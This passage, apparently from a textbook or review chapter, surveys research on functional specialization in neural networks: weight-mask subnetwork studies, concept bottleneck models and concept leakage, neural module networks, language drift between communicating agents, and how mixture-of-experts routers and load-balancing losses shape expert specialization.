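Specialization might also develop inside a network that has no designed modules. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for it in individual weights. They say a network specializes if it uses different weights for different functions, and reuses weights if it performs the same function in two places with the same weights. An engineer would want both properties in a program, with separate routines for addition and multiplication, and the same addition routine used wherever the program adds.

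The method starts with a trained network and freezes its weights. It then uses examples of only one function to learn a mask, which is a list of yes-or-no decisions about which weights to keep. A penalty on kept weights favours masks that leave out weights unnecessary for the function. The kept weights form the subnetwork for that function.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input selected between them. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights near the inputs and outputs but fewer in the hidden layers, so the networks specialized to some degree. With only its addition weights left, a feed-forward network given a multiplication problem tended to add instead. Under the same conditions, an LSTM, a type of recurrent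 network, tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The function was identical, and so were the distributions of the numbers. They learned a mask for the first sum, then tested the masked network and its complement, which contained only the discarded weights. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows (random guessing would give 1 percent):

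| Network and weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, selected for a + b | 100 | 1 |
| Feed-forward, all other weights | 20 | 94 |
| LSTM, selected for a + b | 100 | 1 |
| LSTM, all other weights | 2 | 100 |

The networks had learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are located than on how similar the functions are. They argue that to reuse a function, the network must carry different inputs to the same place in the same format, which is hard to learn because ordinary weights transform data while passing it on.

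Csordás and colleagues found a related form of duplication in networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. The networks learned from every kind of command, but the researchers then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself. In an LSTM, the mask discarded almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump move. The masked networks did much worse on commands that combined "jump" with other words. Although the same rules governed all these commands, the networks had relied on extra weights for particular combinations.

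A network with spare capacity tends to learn the same thing more than once. In a further experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained one network on a series of scrambled versions of the same digit images and froze the weights each version used. Until free weights ran out, later versions shared few weights with earlier ones, so the network learned much the same processing again for each version. Béna and Goodman's modules also duplicated work when they had capacity to spare, with both learning to identify the same digit. Scarcity reduced duplication in both studies, by making Béna and Goodman's modules divide the work and by making the scrambled-image tasks share weights.

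A search over masks can find a subnetwork that performs well even in a random, untrained network. Béna and Goodman, who used a similar method for their third measure, checked for this and found that masks worked substantially better on trained networks. So the results of a mask search partly reflect training, but finding a subnetwork for addition does not prove that the complete network uses those weights as a unit.

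Training can also discourage duplication directly. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained one network on five arithmetic rules, such as a + b, ab and a(a + b). They added a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes unneeded weights to zero. They then silenced weights one at a time to see which rules each weight affected, and scored each layer by how far its important weights served single rules. The median score in the deepest hidden layer was about 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a fairly strong one. The first layer stayed relatively unspecialized, as expected if all the rules need similar processing of the input.

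The subnetworks that Shi and colleagues extracted kept most of their accuracy on their own rule and lost accuracy on the others. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing them, worked much less well. Each rule had its own output units, which by Csordás and colleagues' account should alone favour separate weights. But the unpenalized network had the same output units and scored low, so the penalty made a difference.

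A researcher who looks only at individual neurons may miss specialization. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tested recurrent networks for double dissociation, in which one deletion harms task A but not task B and another does the reverse. For one pair of tasks, deleting single neurons gave a score of 0, while deleting directions, which are fixed combinations of many neurons, gave scores of up to 0.47. The network had separated the tasks along directions that did not match individual neurons. This is little help to an engineer who wants to remove a particular module, because the tasks would have to be separated along that module's boundary.

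### What a module has to be kept from receiving

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, derived mathematically what specialization requires in a simple case. They studied linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums but still learn in distinct stages when they have a hidden layer.

Each item in Jarvis and colleagues' data has two descriptions. The first lists features that items share, such as large or small, square or round, red or blue. The second is a tag, an input that is on only for that item. Some outputs depend only on the features, and others are unique to each item. A network can produce the feature outputs from the features or by memorizing the answer for each tag. Both ways fit the training data, but memorized answers are useless for a new item. They therefore want a mapping from features to feature outputs that ignores the tags.

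Such a mapping needs much less data. Three two-valued features make eight possible items, and a network has to see all eight to learn the full task. The mapping between features alone needs just three items, provided none repeats information in the others. Three random items are enough 57 percent of the time, and four are enough 91 percent of the time.

During training, the network's mapping is a sum of modes, each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. The strength π of a mode grows from a small starting value π₀ according to

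π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) exp(−2λt/τ)]

Here λ is the strength of the correlation between the two patterns, δ measures how much the input pattern varies, and τ sets the speed of learning. The network learns strongly correlated patterns first, and each mode levels off at λ/δ.

The difficulty is that the mode which produces the feature outputs draws on the tags as well. Both kinds of input predict the right answer on the training items, so gradient descent strengthens both at once. With n features and k copies of the tags, each of strength r, the paper's formulas imply that the feature itself supplies this share of the output:

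2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + k r²)

In one of the paper's examples, n is 3, k is 3 and r is 1, so 8/11 of the output comes from the feature and 3/11, or 27 percent, from the tags. Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network never learns the pure mapping for any dataset in their family. But the tags' share can be small, and with ten features and the same tags it would be about 0.3 percent.

Jarvis and colleagues then divided the network into two modules, one for the feature outputs and one for the item-specific outputs. When both modules still received all the inputs, the feature module continued to use the tags, and by the same formula their share stayed at 3/11. The feature module learned the pure mapping only when it received features alone. Including any item-specific outputs among its outputs also removed the benefit.

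Joint training contributes almost nothing to specialization in the successful design. The two modules share neither inputs nor outputs, and the total loss is the sum of their squared errors, so neither module's gradient depends on the other. Someone also had to assign every input and output to the correct module beforehand, and Jarvis and colleagues leave open how a system could learn to do this.

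Jarvis and colleagues tested the theory with images, and the results supported it. They placed three handwritten digits side by side to form a number from 0 to 999. The network had to give each digit separately and also identify the whole number as one of 1,000 categories. In a single convolutional network, learning the separate digits was tied to learning the whole numbers, and the digit outputs generalized poorly. When each kind of output had its own set of convolutional layers, with half as many filters in each set, the error on the separate digits was close to zero on both training and test images. Both sets of layers received the same image, so dividing the outputs was enough to help. The image contained no explicit tag that a digit module could use as a shortcut.

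Natural data often contain such shortcuts. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to recognise the colour red. If many red objects in the training images are Ferraris with a visible logo, the module may learn to respond to the logo as well. Similarly, the biology part of the laboratory assistant might learn to rely on the typical phrasing of biology questions if that phrasing helps predict the answer.

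### How far the toy results carry over

These experiments used small networks and simple tasks. Béna and Goodman point out that specialization failed even in a setting that seemed ideal for it, so it may also fail in messier ones. But they also suggest that a setting this simple might prevent specialization that would develop in a larger system. The experiments show by counterexample that separate modules and a separable task do not guarantee specialization, but they cannot show how often it fails in large models.

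Mittal and colleagues list several limits of their work. They did not tune hyperparameters such as the learning rate, but used generic values that seemed to work decently. Better settings might have narrowed the gap to GT-Modular. Their networks also received new data at every training step, which rules out overfitting as an explanation but may hide an advantage of specialization. Jarvis and colleagues' example suggests that this advantage could be a need for less data, because a mapping restricted to the right inputs can be learnable from far fewer examples. The rules were simple, free of noise and equally common. There was also always exactly one module per rule, whereas language has no agreed list of rules to match with the modules of a large model.

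The training method also limits these results. All the end-to-end models blended their modules' outputs, and Mittal and colleagues say that selecting only a few modules might improve specialization or make collapse worse. They also did not use load balancing, which they suggest as a possible remedy. Load balancing would prevent idle modules but would not by itself produce specialists, because the load is also balanced when every module has equal weight on every rule.

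A recent paper, *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divides a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons and activates only the group that responds most strongly. One extra term in the loss rewards a clear choice of group for each image, and another rewards balanced use of the groups over many images. Together, these terms increase the mutual information between images and groups, which is close to what Mittal and colleagues measure for rules and modules. On a set of 100 image classes, the network sent related classes, such as different dogs, to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. Its accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Nobody knows the correct division for these images, so we can't tell how close the groups came to it.

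In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) analysed data that fall into hidden clusters, each with its own simple function. They proved that a mixture of experts trained with stochastic gradient descent can split the problem into these clusters, while an ordinary network fails to detect them. Gradient descent can easily pick up each cluster's function when that cluster is isolated, but the signal is harder to detect when the clusters are mixed. An expert that makes some progress on one cluster therefore has an easier problem than a network that has to learn all of them together. The proof shows that gradient descent does not inevitably lead to poor specialization, although it covers only one family of regression problems.

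## Whether the signals passed between modules keep their meaning

When modules run in series, whether they stay specialized also depends on the signals between them. The biology part of the laboratory assistant does biology only if the numbers it passes to the code part represent biological facts. Training that scores only the final answer does not determine what those numbers represent.

Suppose module g turns an input x into a signal and module f turns the signal into an answer, f(g(x)). Let h be any invertible function, which means that another function, h⁻¹, undoes it. Now change g so that it also applies h to its output, and change f so that it first applies h⁻¹ to its input:

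f(h⁻¹(h(g(x)))) = f(g(x))

The answer is the same for every input, so the loss is the same too. As an example, let g count the bone spurs in a knee x-ray and let f double the count to get a severity score. The function h(c) = 10 − c undoes itself, so it can serve as both h and h⁻¹:

With the original encoding, the signal is 3 and the answer is 2 × 3 = 6. After re-encoding, the signal is 10 − 3 = 7 and the answer is still 2 × (10 − 7) = 6.

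Both systems are equally accurate, but a doctor who inspected the re-encoded one would read its signal as seven bone spurs. If she corrected the signal to 3, the score would rise from 6 to 2 × (10 − 3) = 14.

This argument does not show that training will produce a strange code. Modules that start with a sensible code may stay close to it, although the final loss does not favor doing so. The argument also assumes that the modules can compute the re-encoded versions. If f can only add up its inputs, for example, it cannot decode an arbitrary code. Yosinski and colleagues found upper layers that were fitted to particular lower layers, which shows that dependence on a private code can arise in practice.

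### Concept bottleneck models

One way to fix the meaning of a signal is to label it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks in which one module, g, predicts concepts that people have named, and another, f, predicts the answer from those concepts alone. One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

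They compared three ways of training the two modules:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two modules meet only after training.
- In sequential training, g learns first. It is then frozen, and f learns from its predictions.
- In joint training, both learn at once from the sum of the answer loss and λ times the concept loss. As λ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary end-to-end training.

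The errors on new images were as follows (x-ray grades run from 0 to 3, and the error is the root mean square):

| Training | Error in x-ray grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End to end, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The last attribute figure comes from a linear readout that Koh and colleagues trained on the finished network. The readout's higher error fits the re-encoding argument, since nothing in that network's training encouraged it to represent the attributes in an easily readable form.

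These models are attractive mainly because a user can correct a concept and get a new answer. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best with all ten corrected, because its f was trained on true concepts. But when Koh and colleagues reduced λ to 0.01 in the joint x-ray model, supplying the true concepts made the answers slightly worse. The doctor in the example had the same problem, because f no longer used the signal in the way its label suggested.

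### Concept leakage

Joint training can keep the concept predictions accurate and still change what they convey, because the answer module usually receives a number such as 0.93 even though the concept itself is only a yes or a no. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which are true of both cats and dogs. The concept module can give "fur" a slightly higher probability for cats and "tail" a slightly higher one for dogs. The answer module can then tell cats from dogs just by comparing the two numbers.

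Training favours this hidden code because it can lower the answer loss by much more than it raises the concept loss. If both probabilities are 0.95, the concept loss is about 0.10, and lowering one of them to 0.93 raises it to about 0.12. If nothing in the signal distinguishes a cat from a dog, the answer loss is at least 0.69 on average. With the hidden code, it can fall almost to zero. Researchers call it concept leakage when a signal that is supposed to encode only a named concept carries extra information.

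Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage on the x-ray task by training models with only one concept each. They also gave a separate predictor the true value of the same concept. Its error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. A signal that carried only an estimate of the concept should not lead to so much lower an error than the true value, so the joint models' signals must have contained other information about the x-ray. Independent models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to those of the predictor given the true concept.

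Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept module to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that contained neither. They then froze it and trained a second module to predict from its two outputs whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept labels were useless for this task because they were the same for every image. Yet the second module was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predicted probability of "four" reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits, so even tiny probabilities contain some information about the digit's shape.

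In that experiment, the second module used information that was in the signal by accident. Joint training also rewards the first module for adding more. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts and an answer that was "yes" when at least two of them were true. The model had labels for only two of the concepts and one signal for each of those two. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A predictor given the true values of the two labelled concepts scored 0.875, but the jointly trained model scored 0.999. Each of its two signals also predicted the third concept, with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

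Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled third signal to carry the missing concept. But it did not consistently represent that concept, and it sometimes contained information about the other two concepts.

Havasi and colleagues measured how leakage affects the concepts themselves. In the table, "soft" models pass probabilities to the answer module and "hard" models pass only yes or no. The figures are percentages of bird photographs, and a photograph counts in the first column only if the model got all 112 attributes right.

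| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, each attribute predicted in light of earlier ones | 81.4 | 81.7 |

At λ = 0.01, the joint model almost never described a bird correctly, yet it identified the species correctly four times out of five. Koh and colleagues had used the same λ for their joint bird model, and its average attribute error of 3.1 percent looked excellent, so an average over many concepts can hide the problem. Between λ = 1 and λ = 0.1, species accuracy rose by 7 points while attribute accuracy hardly moved, so checking the concepts would not have shown that the signal had changed.

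Correcting the concepts revealed that they carried hidden information. In Havasi and colleagues' joint soft models, species accuracy fell as more predicted attributes were replaced with true ones, because each correction erased the hidden information. The hard models improved with every correction.

### Measuring leakage

Recent work measures leakage with mutual information, the same quantity that Mittal and colleagues used to score specialization. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a score called concept-task leakage. For a true concept c, its predicted version ĉ and the answer y, the score is

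CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where I is mutual information and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. If the answer is worth 1 bit, the true concept supplies 0.2 bits and the predicted one supplies 0.5, the score is 0.3. A companion score, inter-concept leakage, measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do.

A model can have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a newer design called ProbCBM, and 0.002 for a third design, ECBM. Each score comes from a single training run. ECBM scored so low because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image.

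*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage more simply, as how much more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. By this definition, Mahinpei and colleagues' odd-or-even model leaked 19 percentage points, but Havasi and colleagues' joint bird models would show no leakage. The true bird attributes are enough to identify nearly every species, so a model that is right 82 percent of the time is no more accurate than the best predictor, even if it got all the attributes right in only 0.1 percent of cases.

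### Limiting the signal or accepting some leakage

Hard concepts are the simplest remedy, since a yes or no leaves little room for a hidden code. They lose accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete or when the concepts depend on one another, as "fur" and "scales" do. Havasi and colleagues handled the dependence by predicting the concepts one after another, and the last row of their table shows the result. Training this sequential predictor on the birds took roughly five times as long as training a soft model. For missing concepts, they added a separate channel of unnamed yes-or-no signals, which a user can leave out to get an answer based only on the named concepts. Corrections still worked with this channel in place. Mahinpei and colleagues caution that even hard concepts can leak, because a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the input on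 simple images.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the usual concept loss, which requires each signal to contain its concept but does not forbid it to contain anything else. They add a penalty that, for a yes-or-no concept, pulls the signal toward +3 when the concept is present and toward −3 when it is absent. The penalty also discourages re-encoding, because using any other code increases the loss.

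They measured leakage as the share of the uncertainty about unlabelled features that the signals remove, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. The results, in percent, include Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs:

| Data and model | Leakage | Accuracy on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, no penalty | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| Shapes3D, weak penalty | 2.5 | 100.0 |
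| Shapes3D, strong penalty | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 18.5 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-10, strong penalty | 17.6 | 70.5 |
| Birds, no penalty | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Birds, strong penalty | 2.4 | 73.5 |

In Shapes3D, the task was to predict an object's shape, and the named concepts carried almost no information about it. The ordinary bottleneck model still got every shape right, so nearly all its success came from leakage. With the weak penalty, measured leakage fell to 2.5 percent but accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The measure covered only floor and wall colours, and information about the shape must still have been getting through. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed very little leakage, so the method has worked much better on simple scenes than on photographs.

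Almudévar and colleagues regard the lost accuracy as the price of an honest signal. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, takes the opposite view. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. What matters on this view is whether a user can still correct the concepts, and training can encourage that directly. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the loss for which the concept signals are set to their true values before f computes the answer:

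L_int = average of −log P(y | signals with every named concept set to its true value)

The answer module must then be able to read the concepts in the same code that a user's corrections will use, even if the signals also contain other information. Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds with only 22 named attributes and 500 additional unlabelled signals. The model identified 73.3 percent of the species, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model without the extra signals, and corrections improved its answers. It also relied on the concepts in much the same way as the independent model, matching an average of 4.3 of that model's five most heavily weighted signals for each species. Without the extra term, it matched only 2.0.

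The added term even gave meaning to signals that had no concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 random-looking neurons in an ordinary network and, during training, used them to stand in for the attributes whenever the true values were inserted. After training, each neuron's activity predicted its attribute with an average AUC of about 0.81.

These results show that leakage does not always make a model impossible to correct. However, the 500 unlabelled numbers can still carry any information that helps with the answer. That is acceptable if the designer wants a model that users can correct, but not if the designer wants a module that passes on only the named concepts.

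### Modules named after steps of reasoning

Neural module networks have no fixed sequence of modules. For each question, they assemble a small program from a stock of modules with names such as "find", "filter" and "count". For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The program accurately explains the answer only if each module does what its name suggests. Suppose a picture shows three dogs, two of them black, and the network has to count the black ones. "Find" should select all three dogs, and "filter" should keep the two black ones. If "find" selects only the two black dogs and "filter" lets everything through, the count is still 2 and the loss is the same.

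Using the same module in many programs ought to keep the meaning of its output consistent, since checking whether all the dogs are black requires a "find" that selects every dog. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) show that reuse does not always have this effect. In their example, a network correctly judged that sentence false even though its "find" module missed one of the dogs because it was doing part of the work of "filter".

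To test whether modules perform the steps they are named for, Subramanian and colleagues had people mark the correct output of each module for 536 examples with pictures and 215 with text passages. For pictures, they compared the regions a module selected with the regions people had drawn. Networks trained only on final answers did not learn to perform those steps, even when the experimenters supplied the correct program for every picture.

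Much depended on how powerful the later modules were. One version of "count" received the visual features of the selected regions and could do some of the finding and filtering itself, which made the earlier modules less faithful to their names. Another version had no parameters and added up the probabilities that the earlier modules gave to each region. It could not learn to read any other meaning into those probabilities, so the earlier modules got direct feedback about their own outputs. But it counted overlapping regions twice, and it counted twenty regions that each had a 5 percent probability of showing a dog as one dog. A third version had no access to the visual features and fewer than 300 parameters, which were enough to discount overlaps and unlikely regions.

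The set of modules also has to suit the task. To find the longest touchdown in a report of an American football game, "find" should select all the touchdowns and another module should pick the longest. If the second module is missing, "find" has to do both jobs. Subramanian and colleagues also warn against a catch-all module that reads the answer straight from the text. Whenever the network uses it, the other modules get no training, and the shared text encoder learns to do the reasoning internally.

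Direct supervision helped too. Subramanian and colleagues first trained "find" and "filter" on simpler questions, such as whether a picture contains any red cars, for which they had the correct regions. In a transformer, the numbers for "dogs" in the phrase "black dogs" can already contain information about "black", which lets "find" do the filtering. They therefore also gave the modules word representations without this context, which made the modules more faithful. Jarvis and colleagues' feature module likewise learned the intended mapping only when it had no access to the item tags. Together, Subramanian and colleagues' changes made their modules much more faithful with little loss of accuracy.

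### Agents that communicate in language

Signals can lose their meaning even when they are sentences in ordinary language rather than lists of numbers, because the agents exchanging them can use words to mean something other than what they usually mean. Suppose one agent translates a text into English and another translates the English into a third language. If the first agent swaps "cat" and "dog" and the second swaps them back, the final translation is perfect but the English in between is wrong.

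Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, studied a translation game of this kind, in which they could check the intermediate text as well as the final result. The agents already used natural language and were then trained further with policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method that makes outputs more likely when they have led to high rewards. They were rewarded only for successful communication. The intermediate language changed, which is known as language drift, and the agents' word choice became flatter and more repetitive than in natural language.

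One way to counter the drift is to reward messages to which a language model assigns high probability. Lee and colleagues found that this reduced the drift somewhat and helped with syntax, but it did not preserve the meaning and made the agents overuse common grammatical words. A language model can miss the swapped animals because "the dog chased the cat" is as good a sentence as "the cat chased the dog", but a picture of the scene can reveal the swap. The agents kept the original syntax and meaning best, and communicated most successfully, when training also included a loss that tied the messages to pictures. In this game, then, keeping the language stable did not reduce the reward.

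In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) propose two sources of learning for agents that play a game in which a speaker describes something and a listener has to identify it. The speaker learns how language works from image captions written by people, so it only has to learn what is worth saying from the game's reward. As with the labelled concepts and the marked image regions, the meaning comes from data outside the shared reward.

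The same problem can arise when developers train several language-model agents as a team, such as a planner and a second agent that carries out the plan. A reward for the team's final result is equally high if the planner writes out the whole solution for the second agent to copy, or if the second agent ignores the plan and solves the problem alone. In the first case the planner has taken over the second agent's role, and in the second the planner has become idle. The translation experiments studied the meaning of messages between much simpler agents, so they cannot show how often either outcome occurs in such teams. A developer could check by replacing one agent with a copy from before the joint training. If the team does just as well with a planner that writes nothing useful, the original planner was idle. If the team fails with a competent planner that writes ordinary English, the agents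 probably depend on a code of their own.

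## How a router learns to choose experts in a language model

In a mixture-of-experts language model, the router determines which experts learn from which text. It starts with random weights and learns alongside the experts from the same loss. Whether the experts specialize therefore depends on how the router's early choices change during training. It also depends on load balancing, which spreads tokens across the experts.

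### What one token teaches the router

The router's matrix W has one row, wᵢ, for each expert i. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers x, its hidden state, and expert i's score is the dot product sᵢ = wᵢ · x, which is large when wᵢ and x point in similar directions. In the earlier example with four experts, a layer that selects experts before applying the softmax runs experts 1 and 2 with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

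Let aᵢ be the rate at which the prediction loss would rise if expert i's output got more weight. The chain rule then gives, for each selected expert,

∂L/∂wᵢ = pᵢ (aᵢ − ā) x

where ā is the weighted average of a over the selected experts. Suppose a is −1 for expert 1, whose output helps, and +1 for expert 2. Then ā is −0.46, and the factors in front of x are −0.39 and +0.39. A training step raises expert 1's score on this token and lowers expert 2's.

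Experts 3 and 4 never ran, so their rows get no gradient from the prediction loss unless the layer applies the softmax before selecting experts. Even then, the gradient does not depend on what those experts would have produced. Either way, the router cannot learn from this token that expert 4 would have done better.

*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) points out that the gradient on the incoming weights of each neuron in a selected expert's first layer is also a multiple of x. The expert and its router row therefore accumulate updates from the same tokens. If wᵢ moves by c·x, the score of another token x′ changes by c(x · x′), so similar tokens become more likely to go to the expert that has just learned from x.

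Ahrac and colleagues found signs of this coupling in trained models. In one test on OLMoE, they kept the choice of experts fixed but removed the part of the experts' input that lay along their router rows. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction. The experts were evidently using some of the same information that the router had used to choose them.

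They also replaced the learned router in a model with 1 billion parameters with a similarity rule. Each expert kept a running average of the hidden states it had received, and each token went to the experts whose averages were most similar to its own hidden state, with a small correction for load. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for a learned router. The gap was widest for rare tokens and for tokens on the border between experts. These results suggest that much of what the learned router did was group tokens by similarity, although the comparison covers only one small model design.

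### How early leads grow

According to *Robust Experts* (2025), random starting weights and random first batches give experts unequal scores before any learning. As with Jacobs and colleagues' gate, these early differences then grow, and some experts may get no training signal.

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, reduced this feedback to two experts. Whenever the router selects an expert, that expert's score rises with strength a, and all scores decay at a rate γ. The difference y between the two scores then follows

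dy/dt = a tanh(y / 2T) − γy + h

Here T is the softmax temperature, with higher values making the weights more even, and h is any outside preference for one expert. With h = 0, an even split is stable when a is at most 2γT. Above that threshold, even a slight difference grows until one expert dominates. If γ and T are 1 and a is 3, the dominant expert gets about 93 percent of the tokens, and h must exceed about 0.42 in favour of the other expert to reverse this. In this model, selection alone raises a score, whereas real gradients also depend on whether the expert helped. The model therefore describes a possible mechanism and cannot be used to predict how often collapse occurs.

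A neglected expert can be slow to recover even when it deserves more weight. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analysed the simple case of two experts that both run on every token. If the neglected expert has a constant advantage D, its weight p grows at the rate

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²D

The weight p appears squared because a small p shrinks both the gradient on the score and the effect of a score change on p. The weight grows about 640 times more slowly at 1 percent than at 50 percent. With more than two experts, it can recover much faster, depending on how the gradients vary among the other experts.

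Xu and colleagues also trained a small six-layer language model without load balancing and lowered one expert's average weight in a layer to between 0.5 and 4 percent. The weight took about 800 steps on average to return to 5 percent, counting runs that had not recovered by step 1,024 as taking 1,024 steps.

### Balancing within a document or across documents

Developers balance the load to keep experts from going untrained and to increase speed. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and the others have to wait for the busiest one. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) note in *MoE Routing Testbed* that an expert only needs enough tokens over all of training to stay trained, while maximum speed requires an even load at every step.

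The most common method adds a small multiple of this load-balancing loss to the prediction loss:

L_bal = n Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of selections that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is that expert's average softmax weight over all tokens. The loss is 1 when the load is even and approaches n when one expert gets every selection. Since fᵢ is computed from counts and has no gradient, the loss affects the router only through Pᵢ, and it pushes Pᵢ down most strongly for the experts chosen most often. Pᵢ includes tokens that expert i did not process, so the router's weights for rarely chosen experts also get a gradient.

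A great deal depends on which tokens the formula covers. Suppose a layer has eight experts and selects one per token, and the training text has eight equally common subjects. A perfectly specialized router would send each subject to its own expert with a weight close to 1. Its balancing loss would be:

| Tokens balanced together | Shares of the busy experts | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One document | 1 | 8 |
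| Two documents on different subjects | 1/2 and 1/2 | 4 |
| Thousands of documents on all subjects | 1/8 each | 1 |

With two documents, the loss could also fall to 1 if biology used experts 1 to 4 and law used experts 5 to 8. But the next pair may be two biology documents, and then the loss would fall to 1 only if the router spread biology evenly over all eight experts. Over many small batches, the loss therefore pushes the router to spread every document over all the experts. In the large batch, the specialized router already has the lowest possible loss.

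Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demons in the Detail* that most open training software computed this loss on small batches. Each group of chips processes a micro-batch of a few sequences, often from a single subject area, and the software calculated the loss for each micro-batch and then averaged the results. Qiu and colleagues instead combined the counts of how often each expert was selected across all the groups, which requires sending only one number per expert. When they had too few chips to process a whole batch at once, they added up the counts over successive micro-batches.

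Wider balancing improved models of all three sizes they tried. The table gives scores in percent on the MMLU exam and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Total parameters | Sequences balanced together | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 41.6 | 13.6 | 8.17 |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 43.5 | 15.3 | 8.04 |
| 15 billion | 16 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 5.78 |
| 15 billion | 512 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 5.60 |
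| 43 billion | 8 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 5.86 |
| 43 billion | 128 | 57.3 | 46.3 | 5.78 |

With micro-batch balancing, no expert received more than 15 percent of the code or mathematics tokens. With global balancing, many experts received over 20 percent of the mathematics tokens, and the most-used experts were largely the same across several kinds of Chinese text. These figures measure how often experts were used, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test specialization more rigorously.

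A larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of the load, which could have explained the gain. To check, Qiu and colleagues balanced the load over a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, with the sample no bigger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 with global balancing and well below the 8.167 with ordinary micro-batches. The gain therefore came mostly from the variety of the text, not the number of tokens. Weakening the micro-batch loss to an eighth of its usual strength barely helped.

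The timing of global balancing also mattered. In runs of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with micro-batch balancing throughout, 7.283 with a switch to global balancing at step 10,000, and 7.199 with global balancing throughout. Switching later helped less, which is consistent with early routing choices being hard to undo. Global balancing made each step of the largest model 5.8 percent slower, mainly because the load was less even within micro-batches. Adding back a very weak micro-batch loss cut the slowdown to 2.6 percent and reduced accuracy only slightly.

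### Balancing without a loss

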